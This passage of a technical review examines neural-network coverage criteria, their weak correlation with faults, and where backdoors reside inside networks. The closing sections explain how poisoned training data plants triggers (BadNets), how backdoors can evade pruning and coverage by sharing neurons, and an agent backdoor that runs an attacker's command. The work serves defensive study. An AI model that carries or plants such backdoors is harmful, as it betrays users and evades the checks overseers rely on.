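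### Combinations of neurons

A backdoor may depend on several features that are harmless separately, so it is natural to count combinations. *t*-way coverage considers every set of *t* neurons in a layer. Each neuron is either on or off, so each set has 2ᵗ possible combinations. The score is the share of combinations, across all sets, that appear in the tests.

Suppose the nose neuron and the red neuron of Pei and colleagues are in the same layer, and each outputs 1 if its feature is present and 0 if it isn't. A test suite has one picture with neither feature, one with only a nose and one with only red. Neuron coverage is complete for both neurons, but two-way coverage is 3/4 because no picture has a red nose. As in coverage analysis of aviation software, the gap identifies the untested case.

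The number of combinations grows quickly with *t*. For a single layer of 1,000 neurons:

| Neurons per set (*t*) | Sets | On/off combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 499,500 | about 2 million |
| 3 | about 166 million | about 1.3 billion |
| 10 | about 2.6 × 10²³ | about 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

The last column does not give the number of tests needed, because each test produces one combination for every set. Covering a single set takes at least 2ᵗ tests, which is 8 for triples and 1,024 for sets of ten. Covering all the sets in a layer of 1,000 neurons takes more, but still far fewer tests than there are combinations. But a tester cannot switch neurons on and off at will, so every missing combination requires a search for an input that produces it, and such an input may not exist.

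Recording which combinations have been tested also becomes impossible as *t* grows. At one bit per combination, triples need 166 megabytes and sets of ten about 3.4 × 10²⁵ bytes. The tester also has to choose *t* without knowing how many neurons a trigger involves, and covering every triple does not guarantee that a particular combination of four has been tested.

The most extreme criterion requires a test for every activation pattern of the network. A network with 1,000 neurons could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns. Sun and colleagues call this criterion safety coverage and compare it to testing every execution path in a program. It is stricter than SS, but they consider it computationally intractable.

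### Paths through the network

Path coverage also combines neurons, but takes them from successive layers. In the version Ren and colleagues describe, a path consists of one neuron from each of *k* consecutive layers, and the tests should produce all 2ᵏ on/off combinations along every path. Three layers of 1,000 neurons each have a billion paths and 8 billion combinations to cover.

Paths in a neural network are less like paths in software than the shared term suggests. One run of a program follows only one path, whereas every input to a fully connected network passes through all the paths at once, and only the activations along them differ.

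In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) try to define something closer to a program path by keeping only the neurons that matter most for a given answer. Their criterion, Neuron Path Coverage, divides the score of the class the network chose among the neurons of each layer according to how much each contributed. The neurons that contributed most in each layer form the input's critical decision path.

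To check whether these neurons matter, Xie and colleagues set their outputs to zero. This changed between 89.3% and 100% of the answers, depending on the network and the settings. Disabling all the other neurons changed at most 13.9% of the answers.

There are too many possible paths to list, so the criterion groups them. For each class, it sorts the critical paths of the training examples into *c* clusters and merges each cluster into one typical path. It then compares a test's path with every typical path of the class that the network chose. In each layer, the similarity is the number of neurons that the two paths share, divided by the number that appear in either. The range from 0 to 1 is split into *m* equal buckets, and the structural version of the score is

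SNPC = (number of buckets hit) / (classes × *c* × layers × *m*)

A second version, ANPC, replaces this similarity with the distance between the test's activations and those of the most similar training example in the cluster.

Bucketing keeps the calculation manageable, but a bucket records only how far a test's path is from a typical one, not which neurons made the difference. A triggered input and a harmless but unusual picture could fall into the same buckets, so a test suite could cover those buckets with the harmless picture alone.

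### Covariance and causal criteria

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, reject the idea that a neuron is a separate unit like a program statement, because the neurons in a layer work together. Their criterion, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), uses the covariance of two neurons. This is positive if they tend to rise together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and close to zero if there is no such linear tendency. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its activations spread. For a layer of *m* neurons,

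NLC = (sum of |cov(*i*, *j*)| over all neurons *i* and *j* in the layer) / *m*²

and the network's score is the sum over its layers. NLC needs no threshold and doesn't reduce activations to on and off. It also has no maximum. On a network that classifies film reviews, Yuan and colleagues report a score of 1279.81 for the ordinary test set. A score of this kind cannot be complete, and it leaves no list of uncovered parts for an engineer to investigate.

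NLC can also miss a new combination. For the three pictures with neither feature, with only a nose, and with only red, each neuron has a variance of 2/9 and their covariance is −1/9, which gives an NLC of about 0.167. Adding the red nose completes two-way coverage and raises both variances to 1/4, but the covariance becomes 0 and the value falls to 0.125. Yuan and colleagues update the score only when it increases, so it would stay at 0.167.

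Causality-aware coverage addresses the weakness in SS that the example with A, B and P exposed. According to Ren and colleagues, it treats the network as a graph with connections between neurons as edges. To test the edge from A to P, it scales down the other neurons that feed into P, most strongly those whose activations vary with A's. It then recalculates P and checks statistically whether P still depends on A. The score is the share of edges for which the test suite reveals such a dependence. This separates A's influence from B's better than SS does. However, the connection is already visible in the weights, and the test doesn't establish whether the developers wanted the influence.

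### Which criteria are affordable for language models

Before testing coverage criteria on transformers, Ren and colleagues worked out how the cost of each one grows:

| Criterion | The computation grows with | Included in their experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | tests × neurons | yes |
| SS | pairs of tests × neurons² | no, too costly |
| *t*-way | tests × *t* × sets of *t* neurons in each layer | no, exponential |
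| Path coverage | tests × *k* × paths through *k* layers | no, exponential |
| NLC | tests × pairs of neurons in each layer | yes |
| Causality-aware | as for NLC, but in three selected layers, plus the edges | yes |

"Exponential" here refers to growth in *t*, the size of the combinations. For a fixed *t*, the number of sets grows only as a power of the number of neurons, but each increase in *t* multiplies it. SS avoids this growth but compares every test with every other, so a suite of 5,000 texts needs about 12.5 million comparisons. Yuan and colleagues also found SS infeasible on modern image networks and noted that it was designed for ReLU networks, where the sign shows whether a neuron is on. Ren and colleagues left out Neuron Path Coverage because its method of dividing up the score is often impractical in testing and doesn't work for models that generate text.

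Criteria that list specific combinations could identify an untested one, but they were too computationally demanding for Ren and colleagues to use. NLC and causality-aware coverage are feasible to compute because they summarise how neurons vary together over the whole test suite, but a suite can score well on both without containing any particular combination.

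## Does higher coverage go with finding more faults?

If a coverage criterion measures how thoroughly a test suite checks a neural network, suites with higher scores should reveal more faults. Researchers who compared suites of the same size mostly found a weak relationship between coverage and faults revealed, no relationship, or a negative one. Coverage scores are better at showing how varied a test suite is. Earlier papers on these criteria had seemed to support a link with faults because they reported that adversarial examples raise coverage.

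### Larger test suites score higher

*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual early experiment. Researchers measured the coverage of an ordinary test set, generated an equal number of adversarial inputs, added them to the set and measured again. Coverage rose, and they concluded that higher coverage went with finding more faults.

But the second suite is twice as large as the first. Under criteria such as NC, KMNC and SNAC, extra tests can raise the score but never lower it, because whatever the earlier tests covered stays covered. To show that the faults matter, the experiment would also have to add the same number of non-adversarial inputs.

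Chen and colleagues did this for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They started with 5,000 ordinary photographs and generated the adversarial ones with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a very small change that makes the network give a wrong answer.

| Test suite | KMNC |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary photographs | 58.53% |
| The same, plus 5,000 adversarial photographs | 63.83% |
| The same, plus 5,000 more ordinary photographs | 64.50% |

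The adversarial photographs raised KMNC by 5.3 percentage points, but the ordinary photographs in the last row raised it by 6.0, so the first increase is not evidence that the criterion works.

Software engineers have had the same dispute about code coverage. A larger test suite usually runs more of the code and finds more faults, so coverage and fault detection can rise together even if coverage contributes nothing. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) compared equal-sized test suites for ordinary programs and found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and the ability to detect faults.

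Whether coverage scores predict faults matters more to the case for coverage in neural networks than in aviation, where engineers can read the code that the tests missed. Uncovered neurons are much harder to interpret.

### Mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs

Chen and colleagues went on to run a much larger experiment with nine pairs of datasets and networks, including image classifiers, driving networks and a speech recogniser. For each pair, they did the following:

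1. They generated as many adversarial inputs as there were ordinary test inputs, using up to four different attacks.
2. They drew 500 test suites of the same size at random, each with a different mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs.
3. They measured the coverage of every suite.
4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs.

The Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, here the rankings of the same 500 suites by coverage and by number of adversarial inputs. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if coverage tends neither to rise nor to fall with the number of adversarial inputs. Chen and colleagues call a correlation weak if its absolute value is below 0.4.

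There were 29 combinations of network and attack. With 1,000 inputs per suite, KMNC and SNAC gave these results:

| Correlation with the share of adversarial inputs | KMNC | SNAC |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, moderate or stronger | 1 | 5 |
| Positive but weak | 6 | 9 |
| Not statistically significant | 9 | 12 |
| Negative | 13 | 3 |

SNAC did best of the five structural criteria in the experiment, but it reached a moderate correlation in only about one in six combinations. KMNC had many negative correlations. Because the suites are all the same size, each adversarial input replaces an ordinary one, so a negative correlation means that the ordinary inputs covered more.

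The kind of fault can reverse the correlation. For a driving network called Dave, Chen and colleagues altered pictures in two ways, by blocking out parts of the road scene and by changing the brightness. The correlation between SNAC and the share of altered pictures in a test suite was 0.53 for the blocked scenes and −0.65 for the brightness changes. A tester who didn't know which problem the network had could not tell whether to prefer a suite with a higher or a lower score.

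Some of SNAC's positive results probably reflect how unusual the inputs were. On ResNet-20, its correlation was 0.72 when the adversarial pictures came from the fast gradient sign method, but between 0.06 and 0.14 when they came from the other three attacks. Chen and colleagues explain that those three attacks are designed to keep the change to a picture small, whereas the fast gradient sign method is not, and may even produce pictures irrelevant to the network's task. Such pictures can easily push neurons above their usual range.

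Chen and colleagues left the criteria modelled on MC/DC out of the experiment because they take too long to compute. They instead ran a smaller test of one of them, sign-sign coverage (SS), using 200 suites of 1,000 pictures for the network VGG-16. The correlation between SS and the share of adversarial pictures was −0.54. For the same network and attack, the five simpler criteria had correlations between −0.18 and 0.12. The more demanding definition of SS did not help here, but a test of one network and one attack doesn't show that SS is generally worse than the other criteria.

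Chen and colleagues also built suites from ordinary inputs alone and compared each suite's coverage with the share of its inputs that the network misclassified. Across all networks and criteria, the correlation was not significant in 74% of cases, weakly positive in 21% and negative in 5%. This result is less informative than it appears, because LeNet-5 misclassifies only 1.3% of the handwritten digits. Most random suites of 1,000 therefore contain about 13 errors, which leaves even a good criterion little variation to predict.

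An alternative called surprise coverage did better. It compares the activations from each test with those from the network's training data, and counts how many different degrees of difference the tests include. One version had a moderate or stronger correlation with the share of adversarial inputs for five of the nine networks. However, the tester has to choose how large a difference can be before an input counts as irrelevant. When Chen and colleagues lowered this limit to exclude the tenth of inputs with the largest differences, the correlation for ResNet-20 and the fast gradient sign method went from 0.71 to −0.86.

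### Comparing networks instead of test suites

A coverage score might still be informative about the network, even if it doesn't show which test suite contains more faults. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined this in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each attack, which gave them 100 networks including the originals. They then measured coverage on the standard test set, which was the same for all networks trained on the same kind of picture.

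One measure of robustness was the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an input has to change before the network changes its answer. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks in which the test set activated more neurons tended to be slightly less robust. The only positive correlation between a structural criterion and robustness was a weak one, for SNAC on CIFAR-10.

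These comparisons mix very different types of network, which may differ in both coverage and robustness for reasons unrelated to testing. Dong and colleagues also compared, within each network, how much the adversarial examples raised coverage with how much retraining on them improved robustness. They found no correlation for any criterion except top-*k* neuron coverage on CIFAR-10, where the correlation was negative.

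Dong and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the second result. When a test exposes a bug in ordinary software, a programmer can correct the responsible code and leave the rest alone. Retraining adjusts weights throughout a network, so the retrained network may behave quite differently from the original. Finding a fault therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining will improve the network, even if the test increases coverage.

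They also found that NC, KMNC and top-*k* neuron coverage correlate with one another, as do NBC and SNAC. High scores on several criteria are therefore weaker evidence than high scores on the same number of independent criteria would be.

### Searching for faults with and without coverage

Several studies have examined whether coverage helps testers generate inputs that make a network fail. An early one was *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* by Li, Ma and colleagues (2019). According to Chen and colleagues, it used only two datasets and suggested that generated tests may reveal errors more because of the search for adversarial examples than because of structural coverage.

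In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues modified projected gradient descent, an existing attack that uses gradient search, to also reward activating more neurons. This made the attack worse at producing adversarial examples, according to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022).

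Yang and colleagues repeated and extended a study by Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020). Both studies used DeepHunter, a tool that alters pictures, for instance by rotating them or changing their brightness, and uses coverage to guide its search. To see whether covering more neurons leads to a better network, they repeatedly expanded the training data with misclassified pictures that raised coverage, then retrained the network. None of their measures of the network's quality improved steadily as coverage went up.

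Yang and colleagues then retrained some networks on misclassified pictures that raised coverage and others on misclassified pictures that did not. If coverage identifies the more valuable tests, the first set of pictures should have produced better networks. The two groups of networks did not differ significantly on any of eleven measures, with *p*-values between 0.079 and 0.487. A small benefit could have gone undetected, but the results do not justify discarding pictures that add no coverage.

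Gradient attacks also produced a significantly higher share of wrong answers than DeepHunter, which is not very surprising, since they aim directly at wrong answers. But the two methods had found different weaknesses. When Yang and colleagues retrained networks to resist the gradient attacks, the networks' accuracy on the pictures from DeepHunter fell.

This favours DeepHunter, because a tester who used only gradient attacks would have missed some faults. It is weaker evidence for coverage, because DeepHunter also changes pictures in ways that the gradient attacks do not, and many of these changes might have caused errors without guidance from coverage.

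### Counting distinct faults

Most of these studies count wrong answers, which can exaggerate how much a test suite has found. Suppose a digit recogniser misreads every 7 with a horizontal bar. A suite with fifty such pictures produces fifty wrong answers, all from one fault. A suite that produces five wrong answers from five different faults would be more useful to the developers.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) tried to correct for this in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They grouped misclassified pictures by their visual features and by how the network misclassified them, and treated each group as one fault. To check this grouping, they retrained a network on 85% of the pictures in one group, then tested it on the rest of that group and on the other groups. For a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10, the average accuracy was 67% on the held-out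 pictures from the same group and 28% on the other groups. The original network had misclassified all of these pictures. Retraining on one group thus helped mostly with that group, as one would expect if its errors had a common cause.

They then drew 60 random suites at each of several sizes from ordinary test pictures, and compared the suites' coverage with the number of distinct faults they found. They also calculated geometric diversity, which does not use the network under test. It uses a separate image network to turn each picture into a list of features, then treats each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The more the arrows point in different directions, the larger the volume they span and the more diverse the suite.

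For LeNet-5, the Spearman correlations with the number of faults were as follows:

| Pictures per suite | NC | KMNC | Top-*k* neuron coverage | Geometric diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 300 | 0.02 | −0.13 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Geometric diversity's correlations with the number of faults found are significant at every suite size, though still weak by the scale of Chen and colleagues. Among the coverage criteria in the table, the correlation is significant only for NC at 400 and 1,000 pictures and top-*k* neuron coverage at 1,000. Results for other networks are also uneven. On LeNet-1, the correlation for boundary coverage was −0.30 in suites of 100 pictures and 0.32 in suites of 200. With so many combinations of network, criterion and size, a few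 significant results should appear by chance.

The coverage criteria therefore still perform poorly when studies count distinct faults. This means that giving test suites credit for repeating the same error does not fully explain the criteria's poor results in earlier studies.

### Why coverage misses many errors

Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that testers of ordinary code assume inputs exercising the same part of a program either all reveal a fault or all miss it. This assumption isn't always true for code, but it explains why an engineer can test a branch with one input and learn something about other inputs that take the same branch.

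Adversarial examples break this assumption. Two nearly identical pictures can produce similar activations but different answers, because many small differences add up and push the final score across a boundary. Suppose an ordinary picture gives a neuron an activation of 1.21 and its adversarial version gives 1.24. If both values lie in the same section of the neuron's range, KMNC counts them as the same behaviour. This can happen in most neurons while the network's answer changes from "stop" to "speed limit".

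Chen and colleagues, citing Li and colleagues, give a similar explanation for their results. Adversarial inputs are spread widely through the same regions as ordinary inputs, so a criterion that counts which regions the tests have reached cannot separate the two. Dividing the regions more finely does not necessarily help, because ordinary inputs also vary and will reach new sections too.

### Errors compared with harmless noise in language models

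Chen and colleagues compared adversarial inputs with fresh ordinary ones. In 2026, Ren and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison on language models. They made two altered versions of each of their 5,000 correctly classified texts. Both versions had small changes to letters or words, but only one made the model's answer wrong.

In one example, a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" leaves its answer unchanged, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reverses it. If coverage responds to errors, the second kind of change should raise the coverage score more than the first.

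The next table shows the average increase in coverage, in percentage points, when Ren and colleagues added each kind of altered text to the originals. Llama-2 is a decoder-only model, which generates text from left to right, and BERT is an encoder-only model, which reads a whole text at once.

| Criterion | Decoder-only: noise | Decoder-only: errors | Encoder-only: noise | Encoder-only: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
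| NC, *t* = 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| KMNC, *k* = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| NBC | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| SNAC | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 |

The boundary criteria rose by around 20 points, but harmless typing errors caused nearly the same rise. Averaged over all criteria and types of model, the difference between the two rises was only 0.32 percentage points, according to the abstract. The detailed results give 0.28, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

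The effect of errors is small but probably real for some criteria. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five random subsamples, and errors raised SNAC coverage significantly more than noise did in all three model types. The gain in NC at the strictest threshold roughly doubled in decoder-only models. For NLC, the difference was not significant in any model type.

The experiment by Ren and colleagues also tests the claim that newer criteria solve the problem. They included NLC and causality-aware coverage because the papers that proposed these criteria reported that they worked better than earlier ones. Causality-aware coverage increased significantly more in response to errors than to noise, but the difference was at most half a percentage point.

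A tester who sees coverage rise by 20 points can therefore conclude that the new texts differ from the old ones, but can infer almost nothing about whether the model handles them correctly.

### Coverage as a measure of diversity

Supporters of coverage can reply that these experiments test it for the wrong property. A criterion that measures how much of a network's behaviour the tests have explored need not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. That is the role of the oracle, the rule that decides whether an output is right. On this view, coverage should be higher for a varied suite than for a repetitive one. Yuan and colleagues had already evaluated NLC partly in this way, and Ren and colleagues adopted their method.

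One experiment compared the 5,000 original texts with two suites made by repeatedly altering a small selection of them. One altered suite also had 5,000 texts, and the other was larger. If coverage measures diversity, the original suite should score highest, followed by the larger altered suite and then the smaller one. The results on BERT followed this order. Neuron coverage (NC) at a threshold of 0.75 was 83.0% for the original suite, 74.6% for the larger altered suite and 65.7% for the smaller one.

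The expected order appeared in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model on the classification tasks. Most of the failures came from NLC and from NC at low thresholds, where the scores were already close to 100%. The boundary criteria and causality-aware coverage produced the expected order every time.

A second experiment varied the balance between classes. One suite had 2,500 texts from a single class, another had 5,000 from that class, and the third had 2,500 from each of two classes. On Llama-2, NBC rose from 31.3% to only 32.7% when the extra 2,500 texts came from the same class, but reached 45.0% when they came from a second class. The scores followed the expected order in 30 of 33 combinations.

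These results support a modest use for coverage, which is to help testers detect that their suite is repetitive or leaves out a class. However, the suites differed greatly, and testers could see without examining a network's neurons that 5,000 separate texts are more varied than thousands of slightly altered copies of a few.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared random selections of ordinary pictures, a less extreme test, and found no correlation between coverage and diversity. The two studies used different kinds of network and different measures of diversity, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Coverage may reflect large differences in diversity but not the smaller ones between test suites that a competent tester would consider.

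Diversity could still help indirectly, by leading a search to inputs where errors are more common. Ren and colleagues tested this by generating 10,000 altered texts with each of several methods. The basic method made random changes, such as replacing words with synonyms. The guided methods also kept any altered text that raised coverage and made further changes to it.

| Method | Wrong answers among 10,000 texts |
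|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by NC | 1,604 |
| Guided by SNAC | 1,801 |
| Guided by NBC | 1,815 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

Guiding the search by all three criteria increased the share of wrong answers from 15.9% to 20.5%, the best result for coverage in the study, though NC on its own added almost nothing. Some of the gain may not have come from choosing texts by coverage, because the guided search builds new changes on top of earlier ones, and a text changed several times may be harder to classify anyway. Keeping randomly chosen texts for further changes would separate the two effects.

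### Common errors and rare triggers

The faults in all these experiments are easy to find near ordinary inputs. In Dong and colleagues' study, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 81% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of network and dataset. In Ren and colleagues' study, about one in six randomly altered texts led to a wrong answer. A search that moves away from the original inputs in almost any direction will soon find such errors.

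A backdoor's trigger is much harder to find by chance. Small random changes to the pixels of a stop sign will almost never produce a yellow square, and replacing words with synonyms will rarely produce an attacker's chosen phrase. Ren and colleagues distinguish noise-like changes from deliberate manipulation. They leave prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a language model's input, to future work because it "differ[s] fundamentally" from the changes they studied.

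Coverage could still be useful against backdoors despite the weak correlations. An adversarial picture may activate nearly the same neurons as the original, but a trigger might activate neurons that ordinary inputs don't. Those neurons could then show up as a gap in coverage. If the backdoor shares its neurons with ordinary behaviour, there may be no such gap.

Chen et al. and Aghababaeyan et al. counted failures that were already in the test suite, whereas the argument about backdoors concerns failures elsewhere, after every test in the suite has passed. Dong et al. came closer to this by comparing coverage with the network's robustness, but they measured robustness to small changes. A network could recognise a stop sign despite any small change to its pixels and still misclassify it when the yellow square is present.

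The link between coverage and diversity doesn't show that a high-coverage suite would expose a hidden trigger either, because a suite with every type of road sign in every kind of weather might not include a trigger such as a yellow square.

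## Where a backdoor sits inside a network

A gap in coverage can point to a backdoor only if the backdoor has neurons of its own. Researchers have looked for such neurons since 2017, mostly to remove them. Some backdoors depend on neurons that ordinary inputs don't activate, while others use neurons that ordinary inputs also activate.

### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

The stop sign with a yellow square comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early study of what an attacker who controls a network's training can do. Gu and colleagues poisoned the training set by adding copies of its images that carried the trigger and a wrong label.

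At first, a network trained on this set classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as "stop", because it looks like any other stop sign. The label is "speed limit", so the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Weakening the response to red octagons would help with this picture but cause errors on all the normal stop signs. Strengthening the link between yellow squares and "speed limit" also helps, and it causes almost no errors on other pictures, since hardly any ordinary picture contains a yellow square. After many such adjustments, some neurons work as a detector for the trigger, without the attacker having to choose which ones.

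In their experiment with handwritten digits, the trigger was a small bright mark in the corner of the picture, and the poisoned label was always the next digit up. The trained network gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of triggered pictures. Its error rate on ordinary pictures was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor. The attack worked even when triggered pictures made up only 10% of the training set. Other attacks need far fewer poisoned pictures. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) mention one in *ABS* that used only about 50 per network.

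### Three ways to change an answer

A simplified calculation shows how differently a backdoor can use a network's neurons. Suppose that on a normal stop sign the score for "stop" is 6 points higher than the score for "speed limit". The trigger has to reduce this lead by more than 6. Each row of the table does so by 7:

| Neurons that carry the backdoor | Activation on ordinary pictures | Effect of the trigger | Change in the lead per unit of activation | Total change |
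|---|---|---|---|---|
| One silent neuron | 0 | rises from 0 to 2 | −3.5 | −7 |
| One active neuron, driven unusually high | 0 to 2 | rises from 2 to 9 | −1 | −7 |
| 100 neurons shared with ordinary behaviour | 0 to 1 | each rises by 0.1, within its usual range | −0.7 | −7 |

If the backdoor uses a silent neuron, the tests can't reach full neuron coverage until one of them contains the trigger, so the gap in coverage is a clue. A neuron that the trigger drives unusually high leaves no such gap, because ordinary pictures activate it and can cover every section of its usual range. An activation of 9 would count toward the boundary criteria, but only if the tests included a triggered picture. If the backdoor uses shared neurons, every activation stays within its usual range, and only a criterion that measures several neurons together could detect anything new.

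### Neurons that are silent on ordinary inputs

Gu and colleagues averaged the activations of the last convolutional layer in their road-sign network over ordinary pictures and over triggered ones. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not change the activations of the others. Their digit recogniser had filters in its first layer that responded specifically to the trigger. The road-sign network had no such filters, perhaps because the triggers varied in size and angle and the network had to build up its detector over several layers.

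In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested whether backdoors depend on the neurons that are least active on ordinary inputs. They planted backdoors in three networks and ranked the neurons in each network's last convolutional layer by average activation on ordinary inputs. They then removed neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on ordinary inputs had dropped by about 4%.

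| Network | Trigger | Backdoor success before | Backdoor success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser | a pair of sunglasses | 99% | 0% |
| Recogniser of spoken digits | a noise pattern | 77% | 13% |
| Road-sign recogniser | a Post-it note | 98% | 35% |

These backdoors therefore relied heavily on neurons that ordinary inputs barely activated. But the backdoors' success rates fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, or 174 to 210 neurons in a layer of 256. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed up to that point. Many of the neurons removed first responded to neither ordinary nor triggered inputs, so the backdoor's neurons would not stand out in a list of uncovered neurons.

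Pruning also ranks neurons by their average activation, while neuron coverage requires only one test input to activate a neuron above the threshold. A neuron that reacts weakly to a few yellowish objects would have a low average but still count as covered at a threshold of 0. Pruning can therefore remove a backdoor even when all of its neurons are covered.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg also retrained the networks briefly on ordinary inputs without removing any neurons. The road-sign backdoor still worked 92% of the time. If its neurons were silent on those inputs, this is expected, since training usually leaves silent neurons unchanged. The same retraining eliminated the backdoor in the face recogniser. Either its neurons were not completely silent, or retraining overrode them by changing other weights.

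Silent neurons can carry backdoors in language models too. In Microsoft Research's *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues demonstrate this with an AI agent that runs an attacker's command when a certain piece of text appears in its input. The agent uses a model with 8 billion parameters, and seven neurons out of more than 12,000 carry the backdoor. Their activations stay near zero on ordinary inputs. The backdoor worked in at least 98.8% of the tests with the trigger and in none of the tests without it. In a model with 27 billion parameters, a backdoor carried by six neurons worked in 51% to 84% of the tests with the trigger, depending on how much data the attack used. Zeng and colleagues planted these backdoors by editing the weights directly, so the results do not show how many neurons a backdoor learned from poisoned training data would use.

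It would be hard to single out those seven neurons using neuron coverage. The activation function in such models rarely outputs exactly zero, so at a threshold of 0 even a tiny positive value covers a neuron. At a strict threshold the seven would stay uncovered, but so would many harmless neurons, as in Ren and colleagues' measurements on Llama-2. Inspecting the weights works better. AI agents built detectors that, without an original copy for comparison, flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones.

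### Active neurons that the trigger drives unusually high

ABS, a tool by Liu, Lee and colleagues, looks for backdoors by setting the activation of one neuron at a time to various levels and recording how the network's scores change. If a certain level raises the score for one class whatever the input image, the neuron may belong to a backdoor, or it may represent a real feature of that class, such as the wings of an aeroplane. ABS therefore tries to construct a trigger that produces the suspicious activation, and reports a backdoor if this trigger consistently changes the network's answers to that class.

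Liu, Lee and colleagues tested ABS on 177 networks with backdoors and 144 without, covering seven architectures and six datasets. It detected more than 90% of the backdoors in most settings, using only one ordinary picture per class. Neural Cleanse, an earlier tool, looks for an unusually small patch that turns any picture into a given class. On one type of network, Neural Cleanse found every backdoor whose trigger took up at most 4% of the picture, 40% of those with triggers of 6%, and none with larger triggers.

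One of the attacks that Liu, Lee and colleagues describe uses exceptionally large activations in neurons that also respond to ordinary inputs. The overall detection rate doesn't show how many of the 177 backdoors worked this way, because raising a neuron's activation by hand would also expose a backdoor that used a neuron silent on ordinary inputs. The results do support the claim that setting a single neuron's activation to the right level is often enough to change the network's answer.

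Unlike a coverage criterion, ABS does not need an input that produces the unusual activation, and it measures how that activation changes the network's answer. A coverage tool would record the same neuron as covered after a few ordinary pictures. But ABS assumes that one neuron alone can raise the score for the attacker's class. Liu, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attacks may break this assumption, and that testing groups of neurons would greatly enlarge the search.

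### Neurons shared with ordinary behaviour

Attackers can avoid placing a backdoor in neurons that stay silent on ordinary inputs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built two networks in which ordinary and triggered inputs activated the same neurons in the last convolutional layer, about 15% of that layer in the speech recogniser and 3% in the road-sign recogniser. Ordinary inputs therefore cover the backdoor's neurons in that layer, and any neurons they leave uncovered there are not part of the backdoor.

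Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, disable the neurons that are most sensitive to small changes in their parameters, rather than those with low activation. They worked with ResNet-18, a classifier of small photographs with 4,810 neurons by their count. Their method slightly increases or decreases each neuron's weights and added constant, in whatever way causes the most errors on ordinary pictures. Under changes of the same size, the networks with backdoors made more errors than a clean one. Most of their wrong answers were the attacker's chosen class, although no picture contained the trigger.

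They compared this with Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's fine-pruning, which removes the least active neurons and then briefly retrains the network. Both methods used 500 ordinary pictures.

| Attack | Backdoor success before | After fine-pruning | After adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 99.97% | 5.34% | 0.45% |
| Pattern blended into the picture | 100% | 65.39% | 0.46% |
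| Trigger that varies by picture, one target class | 98.49% | 20.73% | 0.88% |
| Trigger that varies by picture, several target classes | 92.88% | 32.36% | 0.86% |
| Patch on correctly labelled pictures | 99.94% | 3.40% | 3.98% |
| Wave pattern | 94.26% | 0.32% | 0.28% |

The blended pattern still succeeded 65% of the time after fine-pruning, so much of that backdoor was outside the neurons that fine-pruning removed. The original version of fine-pruning removes neurons only from the last convolutional layer, so the rest of the backdoor could have been in more active neurons or in earlier layers. Wu and Wang's method almost eliminated the backdoor and left accuracy on ordinary pictures at 93.4%, so the network could classify those pictures well without whichever neurons carried the backdoor. These results do not show whether the trigger kept every neuron within its usual range, which would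 be the hardest case for coverage.

There is some evidence that backdoors in language models share neurons with ordinary functions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Some of the fine-tuned models had backdoors. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that the neurons already had. If a backdoor reuses such neurons, ordinary text can cover them. Auditors can still detect the change by comparing each neuron with its earlier version, but they need a copy of the model from before the tampering.

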